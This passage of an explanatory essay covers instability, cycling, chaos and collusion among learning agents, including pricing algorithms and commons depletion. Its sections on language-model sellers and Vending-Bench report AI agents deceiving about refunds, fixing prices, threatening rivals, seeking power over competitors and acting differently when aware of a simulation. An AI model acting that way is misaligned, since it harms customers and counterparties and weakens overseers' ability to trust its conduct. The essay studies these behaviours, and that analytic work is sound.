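Recurrence requires two conditions. The first is that the motion preserves volume. If the game starts from every point in a small region at once, the region may stretch and bend as play continues, but its volume stays the same. This holds here because the rate at which an action's score grows depends on the opponent's policy and not on the agent's own. The volume is therefore measured in the space of differences between scores.

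The other condition is that paths stay within bounds. Mertikopoulos and colleagues establish this by finding a quantity that never changes during play. With gradient steps in matching pennies, that quantity is the distance from equilibrium. The quantity stays constant in zero-sum games because the changes caused by the two players' movements cancel out.

The two conditions force a return because hourly snapshots of the moving region all have the same volume and must fit into the same bounded space, so two of them eventually overlap. If the snapshots from hours 40 and 100 overlap, running both back by 40 hours shows that the snapshot from hour 60 overlaps the original region, so some paths have returned to it. The full theorem extends this to almost all paths. Preserving volume also rules out convergence, since a region that shrank to a single point would lose its volume.

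Yet these learners easily meet the condition behind Roughgarden's guarantee, because each agent's average regret after time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the other agent does.

If no equilibrium uses every action, the agents gradually drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium and then cycle among the rest. They converge only when the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extend recurrence to networks in which many agents play zero-sum games with their neighbours. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) extends it to payoffs that vary in a repeating pattern, such as with the time of day or the season, as long as the equilibrium stays the same.

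### Shapley's game

The circles in matching pennies are fragile, because any disturbance moves the players to a different one. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave an example of a cycle that draws play towards it. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives the payoffs in a simple form, with the first player's payoff listed first in each cell.

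| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first player wants to match the second player's number, and the second wants to be one number ahead of the first (1 counts as one ahead of 3). In the only equilibrium, both players choose all three numbers equally often.

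Shapley's players learn by fictitious play. Each assumes that the other will keep choosing actions in the same proportions as in the past, and picks the best reply. Suppose both are playing action 1. The second player does better with action 2 and switches. Once 2 becomes the second player's most common action, the first player switches to 2. The second then moves on to 3, and the first follows. Eventually both return to 1 and the cycle repeats. Each stage takes longer than the one before, because the players have longer histories to outweigh. According to *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022), play reaches the equilibrium only from certain starting points.

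*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) explains why such a cycle persists. In Shapley's game, six cells of the payoff table form a ring in which each step is a switch by one player who gains from it. No player can gain by switching alone to a cell outside the ring. Such a ring is always stable under best-reply learning and under the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights update. After a small push, the players return to the cycle, not to the equilibrium.

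Cycling can give the players a higher combined payoff than equilibrium. In every cell of the ring, one player earns 1 and the other earns nothing, so the total is always 1. At the equilibrium, neither player earns anything in a third of the rounds, so the total averages two thirds, and a designer who forced the players to settle there would lower their combined payoff.

People seem to cycle as well. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of subjects repeatedly played one of two games with three actions each. Theory predicted that the equilibrium would be stable under learning in one game and, if the payoffs were high enough, unstable in the other. Play cycled strongly in all treatments, though average play stayed close to equilibrium. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, offer a possible explanation for the unstable case. If players give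 more weight to recent experience, their average play often converges while their policies keep cycling, and in many games the average lies near the equilibrium. The averages alone could therefore give the false impression that the players had settled.

The harm from cycles is clearer in systems that depend on agents behaving in a particular way. Hammond and colleagues cite second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This rule is meant to make honest bidding everyone's best choice. When automated bidding agents learn in these auctions, their bids may never converge to what the items are worth to them, in which case the auction no longer produces the honest bidding it was designed to encourage.

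### What agents don't know about each other

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no learning method of a very broad kind can always reach equilibrium. Replacing fictitious play or gradient steps with a cleverer method of that kind would therefore not guarantee equilibrium.

They call a learning process uncoupled if each agent's adjustment depends on everybody's current policies and on its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Almost any practical learning method is uncoupled, since agents can often see what others do but rarely know what it is worth to them. The theorem doesn't assume that agents are rational or even that they try to improve. It does make several technical assumptions:

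- Time is continuous, and each agent's rate of change is a smooth function of the agents' current policies.
- Every game under consideration has exactly one equilibrium.
- "Convergence" means that play reaches the equilibrium from every starting point, and that close to the equilibrium small deviations die away exponentially.

Under these assumptions, there are games for which the following is true: no uncoupled process converges in all the games that closely resemble them.

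One of the two proofs uses a game devised by James Jordan. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns a point for showing a different side from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time.

If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 yields a little more than the other, the equilibrium moves. Players 2 and 3 still show heads half the time, but player 1 must show heads with some other probability $y$, close to one half. A process that converges in this new game must leave player 1's probability unchanged at this equilibrium.

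But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled process cannot use the difference in player 3's. So player 1 must also stay at rest at $y$ in the original game, where $y$ is wrong. In other words, if player 1 alone is pushed slightly off the original equilibrium, player 1 does nothing to correct it. If $f_1$ is player 1's rate of change and $x_1$ is player 1's probability of heads, then at the equilibrium

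$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = 0$$

The same reasoning applies to the other two players. These three derivatives form the diagonal of the matrix that describes how small deviations grow or shrink. The diagonal entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, which here must be zero. For every small deviation to die away, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts, which would make their sum negative. The process therefore cannot converge in the original game if it converges in all the nearby ones.

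This matters for resilience because an agent whose behavior has been disturbed cannot always tell from its own payoffs that it should return to its earlier behavior. The correct response may depend on the other agents' payoffs.

Better forecasting doesn't solve the problem either. Young describes a related theorem he proved with Dean Foster about perfectly rational agents who try to predict one another without knowing each other's payoffs. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, there is a positive probability that at least one agent never learns to predict the others and that play never converges. If the range is narrow enough, this is certain to happen.

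Hart and Mas-Colell point out, though, that uncoupled processes do converge in some families of games, because knowing the family tells an agent something about the others' payoffs. One such family is two-player zero-sum games, in which each player's payoffs are the negative of the other's. Another is two-person potential games, in which a single function gives what either player gains from any change of strategy. The bridge drivers' game also has a function of this kind, so the drivers all descend the same function as they learn, and their learning goes wrong only when they take steps that are too large or react to old information.

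Agents can also get round the theorem by searching at random. In what Young calls regret testing, an agent picks a policy at random and keeps to it for many rounds. If its regret over those rounds is above a set tolerance, it picks another policy at random; otherwise it keeps the same one. In any two-player game, with suitable settings, this keeps both agents close to equilibrium for as large a share of the time as one likes. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that agents who experiment at random can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one, by remembering only the last two rounds.

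But random search is probably a poor way to recover from a disturbance. Drivers using it after the Dresden collapse would have tried arbitrary routes until they all happened to be satisfied at once. Suppose an outcome is acceptable only if every agent lands in the right tenth of its possible policies at the same time. Two agents searching at random would manage this about once in a hundred joint attempts, and ten agents about once in ten billion. Convergence is possible in principle with these methods, but it could take too long to be useful in a large system.

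### Chaos and the number of players

Cycles are predictable, but learning can also produce chaos. In chaos, the agents follow fixed learning rules but their behaviour never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction fails. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two players who use reinforcement learning to adjust how often they choose each action. In the zero-sum version, play may follow a simple path or a chaotic one, depending on where it starts. When the payoffs are not zero-sum, they found chaos that lasts for a while and then gives way to other behaviour.

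One could dismiss this as a curiosity of a particular game. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, tested how common it is by generating games at random. They drew the payoffs once for each game and then let $p$ players learn, each with $N$ actions. A player gives every action $i$ a score $Q_i$ and chooses it with probability $x_i$:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \Pi_i(t), \qquad x_i(t+1) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}$$

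Here $\Pi_i(t)$ is the average payoff action $i$ would have earned against the others' current policies. The memory loss $\alpha$ sets how fast old experience fades, and the intensity of choice $\beta$ sets how strongly a player favours high-scoring actions. The parameter $\Gamma$ measures how far the players' interests conflict. It is $-1$ when their payoffs always add up to zero, 0 when their payoffs are unrelated, and positive when they tend to gain and lose together.

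When $\alpha/\beta$ is large, meaning players forget quickly or respond weakly to their scores, play settles at a single point. When the ratio is small, the outcome depends on $\Gamma$. Players with shared interests settle at one of several points, while those with conflicting interests mostly end up in chaos, with some cycles near the boundary. In one chaotic run with three players and 20 actions, the probability of choosing a given action varied by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. Total payoffs also went through calm and turbulent periods, similar to those in financial markets.

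The boundary moves as players join. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions, Sanders and colleagues calculate that play settles at a single point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718.

| Number of players | Smallest $\alpha/\beta$ at which play settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

In two-player zero-sum games of this kind, any amount of memory loss stabilises play, but with three or more players, some amounts do not. For players with conflicting interests, the unstable region keeps growing as the number of players $p$ rises, so any given combination of memory and intensity eventually becomes unstable.

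The work by Sanders and colleagues is the strongest evidence that instability may be normal in large systems, but it rests mostly on calculation. A ten-player game with ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs, so they could map the boundary between stable and unstable play by simulation only for two to five players, with just four actions each in the five-player games. Their formula shows only where play stops settling at a single point, and the evidence that chaos follows comes from these smaller simulations.

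It is also unclear how much random games resemble real systems. A congested road is slow for everyone who uses it, and regularities like this may make learning much more stable than it is in a typical random game. Agents can always reach the stable region by forgetting faster or responding less to their scores, but this is not a very attractive alternative, because agents that do so to an extreme are steady only in the sense that they learn very little and choose almost at random.

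*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) suggests that no general theory will predict what learners do. It proves that the replicator dynamics, in a suitably built two-player game, can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. It reproduces the Lorenz system as an example, the simplified weather model that made the butterfly effect famous. The agents in this example have no regret in the long run, even though their behaviour is chaotic.

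### Changing the learning rule

The obvious reply is that these results condemn particular learning rules and not learning in general. In matching pennies, each player reacts to where the opponent is, when it would do better to react to where the opponent is going. The optimistic update makes this change. It replaces $b_t$ with $b_t + (b_t - b_{t-1})$, which assumes that the opponent's next move will be the same as its last, and treats $a_t$ in the same way:

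$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.1\,(2b_t - b_{t-1}), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - 0.1\,(2a_t - a_{t-1})$$

With the same combined step of 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 1 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the players are about 0.6 times as far from equilibrium as when they started, compared with 1.64 times under plain gradient steps. They now spiral inwards. Each player only has to remember the previous round and needs no extra information about the opponent.

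This is a good answer for zero-sum games. Theorists call it last-iterate convergence because the policies themselves converge, not just their average over time. Optimistic methods also provably converge in monotone games, a broader class that includes networks of zero-sum games. Roughly, in a monotone game, small enough combined gradient steps by the agents never push two nearby sets of policies further apart.

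Jordan's three-player game is not monotone, and there the optimistic update fails. Suppose each player takes gradient steps away from the next player's bias, again with a combined step of 0.1. Under plain steps, the distance from equilibrium ends up growing by about 5.4 per cent a round. Under optimistic steps it grows by about 4.9 per cent, so it still doubles every 14 rounds or so. (The exception is when all three players start with exactly the same bias, in which case they converge under either rule.)

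The optimistic correction helps much more in matching pennies than in Jordan's game because the two games are unstable in different ways. In matching pennies, the players drift outwards only because they move in discrete steps, and in continuous time they would stay on a circle. The correction is large enough to cancel that drift. In Jordan's game, the players spiral outwards even in continuous time, and the correction is too small to make much difference.

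More elaborate methods have similar problems. Andrade and colleagues note that algorithms designed to stop the cycling can converge to points that are not equilibria. They also cite a simple game built by Alistair Letcher in which no reasonable gradient-based method can be expected to converge.

Even where a better rule exists, somebody has to get the agents to use it. If only one player in matching pennies adopts the optimistic update while the other keeps taking plain steps, the distance from equilibrium grows by about half a per cent over 100 rounds. That is far less than the 64 per cent when neither adopts it, but the players still circle more or less for ever. A company that runs every robot in its warehouse can give them all the same rule, but nobody can do this for a market or a road network. Hammond and colleagues criticise the research as a whole on similar grounds, because many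 convergence results depend on the assumption that all the agents learn in nearly the same way, which is unrealistic in practice.

### Looking for chaos in real AI systems

Most of the evidence that learning creates cycles and chaos comes from small games and simple learning rules. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time. They still thought it worth preparing for, because chaos becomes more common in theoretical models as the number of agents grows.

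The lack of observed chaos is only weak evidence that such systems are stable. Chaos has a rigorous definition only for systems without randomness, whereas many AI agents choose their actions partly at random, and chaotic behaviour can look like ordinary noise. Rudd-Jones and colleagues therefore propose measuring chaos directly in multi-agent learning, for instance by estimating how quickly two almost identical runs drift apart. An operator who can copy a system could run both copies with the same random numbers, make a tiny change to one, and measure how far apart they end up.

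## The case that learning can make harmful outcomes durable

A system can be stable and recover from every shock while harming the people it affects. If the members of a price-fixing cartel return to the agreed price after each disturbance, the cartel is stable and resilient, and both properties hurt its customers. Learning agents might reach outcomes like this without anyone planning them, and then return to them after each disturbance.

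The theorems on total cost can leave out this kind of harm. Roughgarden's limit applies to the costs of the agents in the game. If those agents are sellers, the total excludes their customers' losses, so an arrangement in which every seller prospers looks efficient.

### How pricing programs learn to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which learning programs set the prices. In the basic version there are two sellers, and each unit costs them 1 to supply. A seller that charges $p_i$ while its rival charges $p_j$ sells

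$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_i)} + e^{4(2-p_j)} + 1}$$

A lower price attracts customers from the rival and people who would otherwise buy nothing. If both sellers chose the best price for the current round only, they would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. Each program picks from 15 prices that cover slightly more than this range.

The programs use Q-learning, as some of Itkin's agents did. Each one remembers the two prices charged in the previous round, which gives 225 possible situations, or states. For every state it keeps an estimate of what each of its 15 prices is worth, so the whole table has 3,375 entries. When a program charges price $a$ in state $s$, earns a profit $\pi_t$ and finds itself in a new state $s'$, it updates one entry:

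$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\big]$$

In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analyse most closely, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.95. The programs choose prices at random at first and gradually experiment less.

The last term in the brackets makes collusion possible. It is the program's estimate of the value of the best price available in the next state. A price cut may raise this round's profit but lead to a state in which the rival also charges a low price. That state has a low value in the table, so the program lowers its estimate for the price cut.

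Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each continuing until neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. By then the sellers were making, on average, 85 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make over competition. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let it return to its own policy. The table shows the typical result when both sellers had been charging 1.78, one of the most common outcomes. The profits are calculated from the demand formula.

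| | Price of the seller forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the seller forced to cut | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Next round | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Usually 5–7 rounds later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The seller that cuts its price earns about 10 per cent more for one round and about 22 per cent less in the next. Prices then climb back gradually. When future profits are included, the cut costs that seller 3 to 4 per cent, and more than 95 per cent of such cuts were unprofitable.

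When the forced cut was small, both sellers priced even lower in the next round before returning to the old price. This looks like retaliation, because a system drifting back to its resting point would have raised prices immediately. Calvano and colleagues also found that collusion mostly disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, or when they gave little weight to future profits. With $\delta$ at 0.35, the sellers made only 16 per cent of a cartel's extra profit.

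The arrangement is very resilient. In 92 per cent of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible states. But their policies had stopped changing by then, so the recovery came from fixed policies that learning had produced, not from continued learning. A programmer could have written the same strategy by hand, although doing so might have left evidence of an intention to fix prices. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and there was none in this case.

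Another test suggests that learning can restore collusion after it is disrupted. Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished training and gave them new partners. The programs had been earning 85 per cent of a cartel's extra profit, but this fell to about 20 per cent because each original pair had found its own way of coordinating. The programs kept learning, and they regained most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time. Repeating the test with learning switched off would show how much of this recovery was due to learning.

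These programs are not no-regret learners, because their average regret never falls to zero. Against a rival that charged 1.78 in every round, a program would have earned about 10 per cent more by always charging 1.58. Regret is calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that a lower price would have provoked. No-regret sellers could not have stayed at 1.78.

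### Long training and artificial markets

The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested needed an average of 850,000 rounds of training with learning and exploration settings in the middle of the range tried. At one price change every five minutes, that training would take about eight years.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open problem but give several reasons not to dismiss the result. Profits start to rise long before training ends. Firms can train their software in simulation before using it, although the rematches suggest that much of what a program learns about coordinating with one rival is useless against another. Q-learning is also slow partly because it updates only one entry at a time, which better algorithms don't have to do.

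The artificial market is probably a more serious weakness. Calvano and colleagues tested a number of complications, one at a time:

- With three sellers the share of a cartel's extra profit fell to 64 per cent, and with four to 56 per cent. Giving three sellers more time to experiment raised it to nearly 75 per cent.
- Random changes in demand reduced it to 80 or 70 per cent, depending on their size.
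- When one seller entered and left the market at random, it fell below 60 per cent. Retaliation became mild, and a sizeable fraction of price cuts paid off.

The last result suggests that turnover among agents, which makes guarantees of good performance harder to prove, also makes a cartel harder to sustain. In real markets, a seller may also lower its price because its costs have fallen, and a rival that cannot see those costs cannot easily tell this from cheating. Rival firms may also use different algorithms, whereas these programs were all of the same kind, which may have made coordination easier.

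Whether pricing programs keep prices high also depends on how they learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what their other prices would have earned. The first kind kept prices high, while the second kind priced much more competitively. A designer or regulator may therefore be able to choose a learning rule that leads to more competitive prices.

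The objection about training time is somewhat weaker now that a seller can use a language model to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested such models in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had trained the models in that market. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

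### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so the researchers could follow each station's prices before and after pricing software became widely available around mid-2017. They could not see which stations had bought the software.

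Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from how the stations set prices. Software should change prices more often, in different-sized steps, and respond faster when a nearby rival changes its price. For each station, they looked for a sudden and lasting break in these three measures, and they classed it as an adopter if at least two of them broke within a few weeks of each other. Many of the breaks came around the time the software was spreading.

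Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. An owner might buy it because margins are already falling. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on local conditions at one station.

Adopting the software raised average margins by about 9 per cent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. The most informative comparison is among markets with exactly two stations, where margins did not change when one station adopted it but rose by 28 per cent when both did. This is the margin over the wholesale price, so a station that earned 8 cents a litre would earn a little over 2 cents more. If the software had only helped each station estimate demand, a single adopter or a station with no competitors should have gained too.

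The increase also took about a year to appear after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The delay doesn't prove that they learned, because the study did not examine the software. The programs might have followed a fixed rule, such as matching every price cut at once, and the owners might have taken a year to notice that cutting prices no longer paid. Some stations may also have been misclassified, since a new manager or a new pricing policy at head office could produce the same breaks. The study is good evidence that automated pricing can weaken competition outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that learning was the cause.

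### Sellers built on language models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight language-model agents. Each paid the same wholesale price and had the goal of maximising its own profit. In one version, the agents could send one another private messages, and they began to collude almost immediately. By the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. In another version, Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

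In the version with private messages, the models mostly showed a disposition they already had. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. It had no experience of this market, and Anthropic describes no training during the game. The agent presumably got the idea from its original training, which covers a great deal of writing about business, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs began with no knowledge of the market.

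The version without messages is harder to interpret, because agents that reread past prices could be learning or following a fixed rule. Clearing the record between rounds, while still showing the current listings, would help to distinguish the two. Matching prices alone would not show collusion either, because sellers with identical costs and products should also end up at the same price under fierce competition, though that price would be close to the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't give the price levels a reader would need to check this.

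The game also doesn't show how durable the agreements were, because Anthropic describes no forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Anthropic attributes the collusion to agents built on the same model behaving alike, which can make the usual competitive dynamics disappear. If this is right, markets where rival sellers use different models should be less prone to collusion.

### Training against hostile agents

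Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which several language-model agents run competing vending machines at one location for a year. The agents buy stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and write to one another. Andon Labs built the simulation and uses it to test how models behave over long periods.

Anthropic's training for Claude Opus 4.7 included business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. According to its 2026 system card for the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for the new model. Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same misbehaviour, but it was easier to cheat and struck worse deals.

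In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson says that the training led Claude to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena, and that all of this disappeared from Opus 4.8 once Anthropic had removed the training. The system card passage doesn't mention cartels or threats, so the link between them and the training is Anderson's.

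Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports only part of this account. It confirms that the lying about refunds and the attempts to gain power over competitors had stopped, but price-fixing continued, though less often. In one run Opus 4.8 accepted a proposal to coordinate and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price, warning one of them that it "would bleed out first". Calvano and colleagues' programs learned much the same strategy by trial and error, although they could not communicate with each other.

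An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had also formed cartels, so the training may have made collusion worse but is unlikely to be the whole cause. Anthropic removed the practice in business and the practice against adversaries together, so its account doesn't establish which one caused the harm.

Removing these tendencies came with considerable financial losses. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The same training seems to have made agents both harder to exploit and more willing to exploit others. Such training also differs from learning during use, because a tendency built into a model's weights is present in every copy until the developer trains it away.

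Later models show no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted the proposals, but GPT-5.5 did not. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

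These cartels may be easier to start than to keep. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined several schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The Arena also encourages ruthlessness. The instructions given to Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in the company profile *Andon Labs*, threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Andon Labs also notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, which may have made it more willing to do things that would hurt real customers.

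### A commons that learners empty

Sellers in a cartel gain at the expense of outsiders. When agents share a renewable resource, learning can lead them to an outcome that is bad for all of them.

Suppose five boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so the boats can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes each. If one boat takes 20 tonnes, only 40 remain, and the lake recovers to 80. To restore it to 100, the boats must take 20 tonnes less than usual the following month, or 4 tonnes less each. The boat that took extra gains 10 tonnes and loses 4, while the other four lose 4 each. A boat that learns from its own catch will therefore take more, and so will the others.

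Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) simulated a shared-resource problem in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents moved around a grid and collected apples, which grew back faster when more apples were left nearby. A patch picked bare never recovered. Each agent learned separately, for its own reward, and could fire a beam that briefly removed another agent from play.

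At first the agents moved more or less at random and picked too few apples to do much damage. As they became better at collecting, they stripped the patches early in each episode and everybody's total reward fell. With still more training they learned to use the beam on their rivals. This partly reversed the depletion because fewer agents were picking at any one time, not because they had learned restraint. Where walls made an area defensible, some agents kept others out of a patch, and rewards became more unequal.

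Agents can also ruin a commons without being trained in that setting. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents a shared fishery and similar resources to manage. Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource, and the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to one another and when the experimenters prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

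In Perolat and colleagues' simulation, the apples returned at the start of every episode, so agents that had emptied the grid could try again. Real fishing fleets don't get this reset. If a fishery collapses beyond recovery, its users may learn exactly what went wrong and still be unable to bring it back.

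## The case that speed, delay and limits on change decide

The same bridge drivers, following the same learning rule, can settle into the best split of traffic or rush back and forth between the bridges, depending on how strongly they react and how old their information is. On this view, whether learning steadies or upsets a system depends on how strongly the learners react as a group, how delayed their information is, and any limits on how they may change.

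### A small imbalance on two bridges

Suppose both bridges are undamaged, so traffic balances at 600 drivers on each, and one morning 16 too many take the north bridge. The north crossing then takes 1.6 minutes longer than the south. Suppose also that each learner on the slower bridge switches with a probability of 5 per cent per minute of difference, which is 8 per cent here.

If 200 of the 1,200 drivers are learners, about 100 of them are on the north bridge and 8 of those switch, so the excess falls from 16 to 8. If 600 are learners, 24 switch, and the north bridge ends up with 8 drivers too few. If 1,000 are learners, 40 switch, and it ends up with 24 too few.

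Let $d$ be the excess and $k$ the combined response of all the learners, meaning the multiple of the excess that they move in one round. The three groups have $k$ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Doubling the number of learners doubles $k$, and so does doubling each learner's readiness to switch. If everyone reacts to the latest traffic,

$$d(t+1) = (1-k)\,d(t)$$

The excess shrinks only if $1-k$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so the drivers settle only if $0 < k < 2$. If their information is one round old,

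$$d(t+1) = d(t) - k\,d(t-1)$$

Substituting $d(t) = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$, whose roots have product $k$. When $k > 1/4$, the roots are a complex conjugate pair with modulus $\sqrt{k}$, so the swings die out only if $0 < k < 1$.

| Information | $k$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Current | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
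| Current | 1.5 | 16 | −8 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Current | 2.5 | 16 | −24 | 36 | −54 | 81 | −122 |
| One round old | 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| One round old | 1.5 | 16 | 16 | −8 | −32 | −20 | 28 |
| One round old | 2.5 | 16 | 16 | −24 | −64 | −4 | 156 |

The drivers with $k = 1.5$ settle when their information is current and swing ever more widely when it is a day late, although nothing about the drivers themselves has changed. (The growth cannot go on for ever. The equations hold only near the balance, and large swings eventually run out of drivers.)

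The first row shows fixed drivers, who ignore the traffic. They never correct the imbalance, but 16 drivers on the wrong bridge add only about a second to the average trip. The delay is much larger when the balance moves a long way. After the south bridge lost half its capacity, the split was 200 drivers away from the new balance, and fixed drivers lost five minutes a day.

A driver who follows a fixed rule of taking whichever bridge the radio reports as faster also adds to $k$, because the equations depend on how many people move, not why. Itkin's threshold agents also followed a fixed rule without learning, and they still swung wildly once the alarm was late. The conditional view therefore puts less weight on whether agents learn than on how strongly they react.

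Longer delays shrink the safe range further. The largest safe $k$ is 0.62 when information is two rounds old, 0.28 at five rounds and 0.15 at ten. Itkin proves a similar limit for a simplified continuous-time model of rule-breakers and a slow institution. In that model, a disturbed population returns to balance only if the strength of the response multiplied by the delay is below $\pi/2$.

Itkin's simulations of Q-learning agents vary the delay and how sharply an institution reacts. When the institution reacted sharply, the share of runaways rose from 10 per cent without delay to 72 per cent with a delay of 30 steps. With the delay held at 15 steps, the share rose from 16 to 64 per cent as the institution reacted more sharply. *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange* (2026) has a similar example with 20 agents, in which a learning rate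 of 0.08 worked when information was one step old but had to be lowered when it was four steps old.

### When the disturbance changes the response

In practice, $k$ also depends on how sharply costs rise with traffic. Damage can change that, so a designer cannot set $k$ just once.

Close to the balance, drivers who use multiplicative weights update behave like the drivers in the table, with

$$k = -\ln(1-\epsilon)\; x^*(1-x^*)\; g$$

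where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, $x^*$ is the share of drivers on the north bridge at the balance, and $g$ is how fast the time difference between the bridges grows with that share. With both bridges intact, $x^*$ is 1/2 and $g$ is 120 minutes. At a learning rate of 0.05, $k$ is then about 1.5 and the drivers settle. When the south bridge loses half its capacity, $x^*$ becomes 2/3 and $g$ rises to 180, because each driver now slows the south bridge twice as much. This raises $k$ to about 2.05, just over the limit.

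So drivers who were steady before the damage no longer settle after it. About 925 take the north bridge one morning and 675 the next, instead of 800 every day. Their average crossing still takes about 42 minutes, compared with 45 for fixed drivers and 40 at the balance. In this case, learning makes the system less stable but still improves its performance during the disturbance.

Growth in traffic has a similar effect. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in large congestion games where costs rise with the $p$-th power of traffic, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/N^p$ as the number of agents $N$ grows. A learning rate that worked in a small trial may therefore be too high after the system expands.

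### When slower learning does not help

If the bridge drivers react more weakly, their choices settle, but in matching pennies smaller steps only slow the players' spiral away from equilibrium.

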